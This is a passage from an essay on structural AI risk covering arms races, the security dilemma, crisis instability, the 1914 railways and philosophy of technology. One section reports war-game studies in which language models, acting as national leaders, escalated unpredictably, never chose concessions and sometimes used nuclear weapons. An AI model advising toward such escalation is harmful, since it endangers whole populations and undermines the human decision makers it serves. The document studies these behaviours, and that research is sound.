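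In the other direction, existing conditions affect how people build and use AI, and can be an important cause of what looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was the Uber crash, which they traced partly to career and market pressure on the company's engineers. They found the same pattern in military planning. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He said the United States would probably adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage because "they're operating at machine speed".

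An adversary's generals could take the same position. Each side would then watch the other for signs of a move, and both might field weapons they would have preferred to do without. If one of those weapons attacked the wrong target, investigators might correctly blame its software. Better software would help, but each side would still have a reason to deploy the next weapon before it was ready.

The two kinds of influence can also reinforce each other. If one side's faster weapons make its rival more fearful, the rival has more reason to rush its own, which makes accidents more likely on both sides.

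A government can often deal with such pressures inside its own borders, because it can set rules that all companies know about and have to follow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main obstacle there was regulators' lack of money and expertise. The problem is harder between countries, since no authority stands above them. States would need to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the line, and have ways to detect and punish anyone who crossed it. The article ends fairly hopefully, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted more historians and social scientists to work on AI, because many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them.

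### From "systemic" to "structural" risk

Dafoe had been working toward this idea for at least a year and a half. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that "extreme systemic risks" could emerge even if AI research stopped and people only added more data, sensors and computing power to existing systems. His examples, from job losses to nuclear stability, covered much the same topics as his slides of about 2017, and they listed bad outcomes more than they explained the causes. Some of the repression he described would also be misuse under almost any definition, since it involves a government that wants weapons that will fire on its own citizens.

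Dafoe came closer to a theory when he talked about arms races, which he said can begin because each side believes the other thinks they are in one. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and newspapers everywhere repeated it. According to Dafoe, Putin was making an offhand comment to schoolchildren about their science projects, and added that Russia would share its AI with other countries. But a foreign government that read only the headline might prepare for a race, and Russia would then have grounds to do the same, even if neither country wanted one.

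The first clear statement of the idea is in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that Dafoe drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018. He contrasted "AI accident risks", which come from a particular system that somebody designed, with "AI systemic risks", which are bad outcomes that "emerge from a system of competing and cooperating agents" and that new forms of AI can make worse. His example was a nuclear war that starts because AI has changed the military situation faster than states can develop new understandings and institutions, not because of an accident or misuse. He gave the idea one paragraph in a document more than fifty pages long and described it as relatively neglected.

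Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe:

1. Totalitarian governments could use AI to make their power very hard to overthrow.
2. Great powers could go to war, on purpose or by mistake.
3. Somebody could build superhuman AI whose goals don't fully match human values, which is likelier if developers are racing.
4. Competition could gradually wear away what people value, because anyone who puts those values first loses wealth and power to others who don't.

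Dafoe treated all four as negative externalities. Amodei and colleagues had used the same idea in 2016, but they looked for a way to make a robot take account of the harm it did to others, while Dafoe wanted institutions that would make companies and governments do so.

How much harm competition does will depend partly on an engineering question, which is how much it costs to make advanced AI safe. Dafoe laid out a range of opinions about this. If safety adds 1% to 10% to the cost of developing a system, most developers can pay for it and still keep up. If it adds 10% to 100%, the result depends on their incentives. Companies might already have good reasons to be careful, or might acquire them after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. They might also be too eager for profit, or too confident, ever to be careful enough. If safety more than doubles the cost, even a cautious developer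 may be unable to afford it while rivals are close behind. People who expect safety to be cheap therefore have less reason to worry about races, even if they accept the theory.

The same agenda lists unsettled questions about races. Dafoe defines a race as any contest in which the gains from being ahead are large enough that participants will give up safety or openness for a better chance of winning. He thought it plausible that races are most dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, but asked whether this was always true. He cited an economic model in which the contest is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

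The word "structural" appears in the slides for a talk by Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. The slides have no date on them, but the conference schedule in Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, places the talk on the morning of Saturday, January 5, 2019, in Puerto Rico, about five weeks before the Lawfare article. One slide shows only the words "accidents" and "misuse". The next adds eight "structural sources of risk", which Dafoe credited to Zwetsloot and himself:

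1. Harms and benefits spread over many people
2. Great uncertainty
3. A problem that changes quickly
4. Advances that nobody can undo
5. Doubt about who is responsible
6. Technology that is easy to obtain and has both good and bad uses (dual use)
7. A subject that takes technical expertise to understand
8. Incentives to compete

The same eight items appear near the start of the talk under another title, "Governance Properties of AI", as reasons why AI will be hard to govern. That seems a better description of most of them. Competitive incentives can push a careful company into taking risks, but the technical difficulty of the subject only makes it harder for officials to notice a danger and respond to it. By February, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had replaced the list with their questions about what a technology does to the people around it. Uncertainty, dual use and competition remained in some form,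 but irreversibility and technical difficulty did not. The revised version is more useful because each question identifies a way someone could come under pressure.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe used the combustion engine to explain structural risk. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, the fast armored attacks of the Second World War, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one negligent or malicious person, or to find a moment just before the harm when somebody could easily have prevented it. The example works better for sprawl and climate change than for bombers, because the governments that ordered bombers knew what they were for. Still, no single government could have kept the engine out of warfare by refusing to use it.

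Dafoe also argued that how much weight people give to structure depends on what they expect advanced AI to be like. He described three pictures, which he thought were compatible:

- **Superintelligence.** One AI system, or a few, become far more capable than any human. The main worry is whether such a system will have safe goals and who will control it.
- **Ecology.** Many different AI systems exist at once. Some act like agents and others are more like services or companies, and no single one of them takes over.
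- **General purpose technology.** AI is like electricity or steam power. Quite ordinary systems change the economy, politics and warfare because people use them everywhere.

Somebody who expects a superintelligence soon will want to focus on the few groups most likely to build it, and on their safety expertise and internal culture. This resembles the version of the ten-company example in which one company carries nearly all the risk. In the other two pictures, the danger and the chances to reduce it are spread over many more places. People therefore disagree about structure partly because their forecasts differ.

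Dafoe thought that the less dramatic pictures were too easy to neglect, even for people who care mainly about human extinction. He compared the situation to cancer, where a policy that reduces smoking can do more good than investing in chemotherapy because smoking, though a distant cause, contributes to so many cases.

One reader of the essay objected to the claim that competition makes people less careful. Makers of cars and baby products often advertise how safe their products are, because customers will pay for safety. The reader argued that competition leads to too little safety only when the danger falls on outsiders. Dafoe accepted that the problem is much worse in that case, but said he was mainly concerned with the part of safety that doesn't help a developer win, since competition already rewards the rest. He added that people will sometimes also accept more danger to themselves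 to stay in a contest.

His reply also defined competitive pressure more precisely, as how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. If the result is mostly luck, or one side is too far ahead to catch, extra effort changes little and there is less reason to sacrifice anything for it. When two rivals are level, giving up a little safety might decide the outcome. The objection and the reply can both be right about different products. A buyer can judge a child's car seat by its safety record, but an AI company's customers may never learn how close it came to a disaster that would have hurt everyone else.

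### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The case involves neither misuse nor malfunction. As Paoletto explained in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret, and ordinary people depend on it for bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

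Three days earlier, the NSA, the agency responsible for protecting the US government's classified systems, had already issued a statement with two other federal offices about discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. This encryption is called post-quantum cryptography because it is designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and doesn't have the same weaknesses.

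The models did what the researchers wanted, since both companies deliberately test for this ability before a release. No one used the results to attack a computer, and Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to them. Yet a great many people, including people who have never used AI, now have less protection than they thought. Organizations everywhere have a reason to replace their encryption sooner than planned, and the two companies moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027.

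The single-agent test gives a less certain result. Two companies made the discovery separately, so if either had never looked, the other would still have found something. The companies also noted that there are laboratories outside the United States, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also thought that telling AI companies to stop this work would be unwise and wouldn't succeed.

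All of that suggests that one company's restraint would achieve little, but the companies have an interest in saying so because they want to continue the research. Two discoveries by laboratories with some of the world's most capable models don't prove that a third is close. If only a handful of groups could repeat the work, their restraint might give defenders more time. The US government may have reasoned this way. Soghoian cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, and had proposed security clearances and a first look at the findings for any work that continued.

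If somebody eventually exploits the weaknesses to read private messages or empty bank accounts, the last step will be a crime, so a defender of the older categories could say that this is simply a misuse risk that hasn't yet turned into harm. But the practical way to prevent the harm is to replace the encryption before any criminal learns how to break it, which requires work from thousands of organizations that have done nothing wrong. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster switch.

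Soghoian worried that people were panicking because they had so little solid information, and that a hurried upgrade could knock important systems offline. These outages could happen even though each organization would be acting sensibly to protect itself, and they could come before anyone had used the discoveries to steal anything.

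## Support from security studies: how fear and speed can lead to war

Much of what countries do to protect themselves also threatens their neighbors, whereas a bank that hurries to replace its encryption doesn't make other banks less safe. Scholars of war and nuclear strategy had studied this problem for decades before anyone applied their work to AI. They developed detailed theories of how a technology can help cause a war that nobody wants, even if no one acts maliciously and nothing malfunctions.

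### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis began with a story from Rousseau about a group of hunters. They can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranked the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst, with an equivalent for states:

1. Everyone hunts the stag. (All states disarm.)
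2. One hunter chases a rabbit while the others stay at their posts. (One state keeps its weapons while the others disarm.)
3. Everyone chases rabbits. (All states arm, and the risk of war is high.)
4. One hunter stays while another chases a rabbit. (One state disarms while others keep their weapons.)

All the hunters prefer cooperation, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay is better off leaving, because being the only one to stay is the worst outcome. Even without questioning anyone's motives, he may suspect that another hunter has misunderstood the plan or can't resist a rabbit. If he says so, the others have more reason to doubt him. Fear alone can therefore prevent cooperation in the stag hunt, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma greed alone would prevent it, because each player gains by exploiting the other.

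Jervis found a similar ranking in a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain an advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and gain nothing. The memo favored building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

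States also face what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to defend itself make others less secure. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and such a navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. (Misunderstanding doesn't explain the whole rivalry. Jervis agreed with the British that Germany had built its own fleet for use against them.)

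He thought the severity of the dilemma depended on two conditions. One is whether offense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together they give four cases:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even peaceful states act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | States threaten one another somewhat, but can usually all feel secure. Most of history looks like this. |
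| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but an attack may succeed. They get a warning when a neighbor buys offensive weapons. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

Jervis's nuclear example of the doubly stable case is a world in which both superpowers keep their missiles on submarines that nobody can find. A land-based missile can destroy another land-based missile before it launches, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not help find other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

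### When it pays to strike first

The security dilemma can produce an arms race that lasts for decades without a war. Crisis instability can lead to war more quickly, because each side gains by striking first and may attack out of fear that the other is about to.

As an invented example, suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 100 points if it suffers a surprise attack, and 20 points if it attacks first, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and hit back. If the state thinks the chance of an attack is *p*, it loses 100 × *p* points on average by waiting, while it loses 20 by attacking first, whatever the enemy was planning. Attacking first is therefore better only if *p* is above 20%.

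Suppose that better sensors let the state find nearly all of the enemy's weapons, so that it loses only 5 by attacking first. The threshold falls to 5%. If the state thinks there is a 10% chance of being attacked, it would have waited before it had the sensors but will now strike. It still prefers peace, its opinion of the enemy hasn't changed, and the sensors work perfectly.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated it by comparing how much worse than peace it is to strike first and to be the victim:

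critical risk = (cost of striking first − cost of peace) ÷ (cost of suffering a first strike − cost of peace)

Under the formula, a government can lower its rival's threshold while trying to improve its own defenses. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to its losses if it struck first. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging. In the invented numbers, if the Soviet Union's loss from suffering a first strike rises from 100 to 200, and its loss from striking first stays at 20, its threshold falls from 20% to 10%. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United States.

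Missiles on hidden submarines have the opposite effect. If enough of them survive that striking first brings a loss of 90, a state will wait unless it is at least 90% sure that an attack is coming. The threshold approaches zero as the loss from striking first becomes negligible, a case Bostrom later called a "safe first strike".

These calculations take each side's fear as given. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether a small initial danger could grow because each side fears the other's fear. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is frightened enough to shoot first.

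Schelling found that fear doesn't build up in this way between two rational people who know the facts. The danger of an attack either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty. In the version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), each player has a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both players know what it is. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. With these payoffs, a player does better by attacking only if the other's chance of attacking is above 50%. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both wait. If one player's chance rises above 50%, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first player, who can see this coming, attacks as well.

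A gradual spiral needs something else, such as nerves or a warning system that makes mistakes. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given amount of spending, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that becomes more worried will "retaliate" on weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to start a war by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, the two sides may settle at a new level of danger or keep lowering their standards until one of them fires. Faster weapons probably make this worse, since they leave less time to check whether an alarm is false.

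Schelling's model only partly supports the idea that no single actor can remove a structural risk. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. In the same way, a state may gain by improving its enemy's warning system, or by visibly making its own surprise attacks less effective. It can also move its missiles to submarines, without waiting for an agreement, which reduces its rival's reasons to strike first. With only two sides, one side's actions can greatly affect the danger, even if nobody is malicious and nothing has broken.

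### The railways of 1914

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so scholars often test these ideas on the First World War. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, 1914, and Germany declared war on Russia four days later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed railway schedules for the speed of the escalation in his 1969 book *War by Timetable*.

The great powers had planned in detail how trains would carry millions of men to the front, and those plans were hard to change. Russia's generals told the tsar that mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt a later mobilization against Germany, so he ordered mobilization against both. Germany's plan called for an attack through Belgium almost at once, so Germany couldn't mobilize and then wait for diplomats to reach a settlement. On August 1, the Kaiser asked to send the whole army east and leave France alone, but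 his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it couldn't be done.

Jervis put more weight on what leaders believed. Prussia had won its wars under Bismarck quickly and with fairly small losses by attacking, and most decision makers expected the next war to go the same way. Both sides thought that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a lead that the other would never make up. They soon learned that trenches and machine guns strongly favored the defender. If they had understood this beforehand, Jervis argued, each army would have rushed to its own trenches and had no reason to hurry into the enemy's territory.

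Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would protect a fleet that stayed in port, so striking first offered little advantage at sea. When the war began, each navy prepared to defend itself, while the same governments sent their armies forward. The theory predicts this difference, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

Several objections make the railways themselves look less important:

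- **Earlier crises ended peacefully.** The great powers had railways and mobilization plans during the crises over Morocco and the Balkans, and still avoided a general war. Jervis admitted that his theory couldn't easily explain this.
- **Germany may have wanted the war.** The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that its leaders deliberately risked a European war to gain power. If so, 1914 is mainly a case of bad intent. Jervis agreed that German policy explained much of what happened, but thought the question of motive partly missed the point. If leaders believe that attacking is the best way both to expand and to avoid decline, ambition and fear recommend the same thing.
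- **The politicians knew what they were doing.** Marc Trachtenberg, writing in 1990, argued that statesmen understood that mobilization would probably mean war. On this view, they accepted the risk and didn't lose control to generals with timetables.
- **Railways also help defenders.** Trains can rush reserves to a threatened part of the front, while an invading army soon moves beyond its own tracks and has to march. The German schedules were rigid largely because the general staff had committed itself to one offensive plan.

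The last point seems especially damaging to the simple railway explanation, because a general staff with a defensive plan could have had the same trains and still waited. A narrower claim is more plausible. Railways made it possible to mobilize quickly, and leaders who also believed in the offensive thought it was too dangerous to be slow. Even if Fischer was right about Germany, the pressure to move quickly may have affected governments with no wish to expand.

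### Finding submarines and entering networks

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with weapons that survive a surprise attack. States hide these weapons to protect them, for example by putting them on submarines or moving them around on trucks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that AI could help find them by collecting and processing data from many sensors. A state that expects to lose its weapons in an attack may then escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would be part of the reason the resulting war began, even if no AI weapons were used in it.

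In Jervis's table, a world of hidden submarines is doubly stable, but it becomes less safe if one side learns to find them. Jervis noticed that states might find it hard to interpret the warning they get from a rival's submarine-hunting equipment, even though that equipment is different from the missiles that submarines carry. A navy also hunts submarines to protect merchant ships, and a government may study how to find them to learn whether its own are safe. If an AI system can do all of these jobs, a rival can't tell which one its owner intends, and the world moves toward the doubly dangerous case. Jervis also expected that a state with no plans to attack would tend to assume that nobody felt threatened by its search for submarines.

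Skeptics reply that the hiding side can adapt. It can build quieter submarines, change their routes, put out decoys, or move trucks under cover when a satellite is due. It can also target the AI with patterns or noises that the software misclassifies, as an altered stop sign can confuse a self-driving car. An attacker would have to overcome all these countermeasures at once, with no chance to rehearse against the real targets.

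The attacker also needs an extremely high success rate. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an enemy has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is about 35%. Even with a 99% chance for each submarine, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single missile submarine can destroy several cities. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make a first strike low-risk. The calculation is less reassuring if one piece of luck, such as stolen patrol routes, exposes the whole fleet at once.

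It also concerns what sensors can really do, while a crisis depends on what leaders think those sensors can do. In 1914, leaders acted on a false belief that attackers had the advantage. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce the danger. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more hazardous if decision makers had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, since they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Governments keep their tracking abilities secret, so rivals have to guess and may overestimate them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves said that the plausibility of the whole scenario remained to be seen.

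Computer networks create a similar problem, which scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. Breaking into a rival's network is a good way to learn what attacks the rival is preparing. But a spy who only wants information needs much the same access as an attacker who wants to shut the network down, so the victim can't easily tell them apart. States also have to break in well before they need the access, so they have a reason to do this in peacetime. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported a widespread worry that AI would help attackers more than defenders, and so increase the pressure to break in early and escalate quickly.

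Garfinkel and Dafoe examined that worry in a 2019 paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. To see why in a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

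| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The attacker does best when both sides search moderately well. If both search poorly, the attacker finds almost nothing, and if both search very well, the defender has already repaired nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of a land invasion, where a defender with enough troops can hold a whole border without leaving gaps.

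If AI mainly makes both attackers and defenders better at searching for software flaws, it could favor attackers for some years and defenders after that. Linux developers fixed a thousand flaws in a single month, which is evidence of faster searching, but we can't tell from that number how many flaws are left or how close Linux is to the safer end of the table. The model also assumes that defenders install their repairs. Many organizations don't, and for them the dangerous period could last much longer.

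### War games with language models

Generals and diplomats may also use AI as an adviser. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to leave any nuclear launch decision to people, but a language model could still influence which options those people see. Researchers have therefore tested how models act when put in charge of imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models available at the time. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to get into arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons, and some of the justifications relied on deterrence and striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

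A newer experiment resembles Schelling's problem more closely. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned it was an accident.

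At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of actual nuclear strikes or more extreme steps. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two were accidents in which the simulation raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario about fear of a first strike.

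The results give mixed support to the view that circumstances drive behavior. Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. But different models behaved very differently in the same situation. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. Payne took these differences as evidence against theories in which the situation alone explains how states act. The evidence is weak, since there were only 21 games across seven scenarios. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

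In one game, Claude wrote of a "classic security dilemma spiral" and then de-escalated. This isn't independent support for Jervis, because models learn from text that includes a lot of strategic theory. Payne's instructions may also have encouraged aggression. They described one leader as tolerant of risk, and told some players that the opportunity might not come again.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the question. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less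 than 2%.

These figures differ from Payne's 95% partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap might come from the scenarios, the choice of models, or how players react to each other. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and they say in the full title of their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, that they don't know.

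The country a model was advising mattered more than the wording. Across all models, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of such answers by at most 8 percentage points. Language may matter too, since some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

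Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their test had no correct answers and no human experts for comparison, and that a difference between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies. The multiple-choice questions also left out ordinary diplomatic steps, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time.

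Some war games use language models to decide both what a country attempts and whether it succeeds. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warned that escalation in these games can therefore come from the model's rulings as well as the players' choices. Matlin argued that such games are useful for finding faults in AI advisers, but that nobody should base military plans on them without auditable evidence that this is safe.

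The models' inconsistency may be the most useful result for the theory of crisis instability. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that relied on such an adviser would be harder for its rivals to predict. In Schelling's model, a state can provoke an attack without wanting war, because its rival will strike first if it sees a high enough chance of an irrational decision.

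## Support from philosophy and social theory: technology as surroundings

In the theories of war, a weapon or a sensor adds to the danger by changing what rivals fear from each other. Several philosophers and sociologists made a broader claim that applies even to people without enemies. They argued that technology is part of the conditions in which people live and affects what they do even when they think they are only using a tool.

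### The tool view

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) thought that most people's view of technology as a set of tools left too much out. On this view, a hammer can build a house or break a window, and the result depends on who is holding it. Winner understood the appeal of believing that "people have politics, not things", since blaming steel or transistors for an injustice seems to hide the people who caused it.

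Like the division of AI risk into accidents and misuse, the tool view assigns responsibility to somebody who can answer for it. It also explains why the same invention has different effects in different places, since one country may use cameras to catch speeding drivers and another may use them to track dissidents. A tool can break or somebody can misuse it, so anyone who thinks of AI purely as a tool has no obvious need for a third category.

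Many social scientists hold a more sophisticated version, in which the social and economic system around a technology is what matters. Winner thought this a useful correction to people who write about the effects of computers without considering that people decided to build them. Taken literally, though, this view implies that the machines themselves don't matter, and that once we know who had power, we can learn nothing more from what they built.

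### Ellul and Heidegger

In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul defined "technique" as "nothing more than means and the ensemble of means". The term covers much more than machines, including surgery, propaganda and military supply. He worried about the way these techniques fit together.

Ellul listed "automatism of technical choice" and "self-augmentation" among the traits of modern technique. Automatism means that once one method is measurably more efficient than the others, people adopt it without really deciding to. Self-augmentation means that each technique makes others possible and creates problems that only further techniques can solve, so the whole keeps growing although nobody directs it. Ellul thought the changes came too fast for older customs to absorb. People can predict what a car's accelerator will do much better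 than they can predict what constant invention will do to their habits.

The first people in a town to buy cars, for example, choose freely. Once most of their neighbors have cars, shops move to the edge of town and the bus company closes for lack of passengers. Someone who would rather walk now has to buy a car to get groceries, although nobody set out to stop people walking. Ellul used the spread of suburbs to make a similar point in *The Technological System*, describing a technological environment that engulfs the natural one while still depending on it.

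Ellul described this process much better than he explained it. Even his translator, who admired the book, wrote that it proceeds "without offering causal mechanisms". Without a mechanism, it is hard to predict when technique will advance quickly, slowly or not at all.

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger accepted that technology is a means to human ends, but thought this definition missed what was most important, which was how technology affects the way people see things. His main example was the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joins the river's banks and leaves the river as it was, while a hydroelectric plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure for turbines that feed a long-distance power network. Heidegger granted that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but only as an attraction that the vacation industry keeps ready for tour groups.

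Heidegger called things "standing-reserve" when people see them as a stock kept ready for use. A claim like this is hard to test, and the break with the past is probably less sharp than he thought, since medieval landowners also saw forests as timber. But he found a gap in the view of technology as a tool, which assumes that people first have goals and then choose tools to achieve them. If tools also affect which goals occur to people, looking only at users' intentions will miss part of the effect.

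### Artifacts that settle political questions

Winner's argument is easier to check because he wrote about particular machines. He used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. He thought a device's design could settle a political question as firmly as a law.

His best example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass. Plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the handling. The machine saved growers about $5 to $7 a ton compared with hand picking, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s, the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000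 jobs.

As far as Winner knew, nobody thought the tomato harvester was the result of a plot, and two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that its inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed decades of publicly funded research that had tended to favor big agricultural companies, so that "some people were bound to receive a better hand than others". The case fits neither accident nor misuse, because the harvester worked and farmers used it for its intended purpose.

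Winner also considered the stronger claim that some technologies can exist only alongside a particular kind of authority. He accepted it for the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any government. He was less sure about factories and railways. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that workers in a cotton mill would have to obey strict rules even after a revolution, because the steam engine set the pace. Winner mentioned self-managing teams in Swedish car plants and worker-run factories in Yugoslavia as possible counterexamples, but he left the question open.

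He thought that for most technologies, people have the widest choice at the beginning. Once they have spent money, installed equipment and formed habits, most of that flexibility is gone.

### The dispute over the Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example is also his least well supported. Robert Moses planned many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses had about two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for twelve-foot buses to pass under. This kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

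The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) re-examined Caro's evidence in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* and found it thin. He reported that it rested on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick decades later. Nearly all American parkways banned buses and trucks anyway, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Other roads also crossed Long Island, and raising the bridges would have cost a good deal and achieved little.

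The historian Campanella initially doubted the story about Moses's bridges. *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (Campanella, 2017) compares 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three slightly older parkways nearby. Clearances averaged 2.73 meters on the eastbound Southern State, against 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 meters on the other parkways, according to the results quoted in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017). Campanella concluded that Caro's engineer was apparently right.

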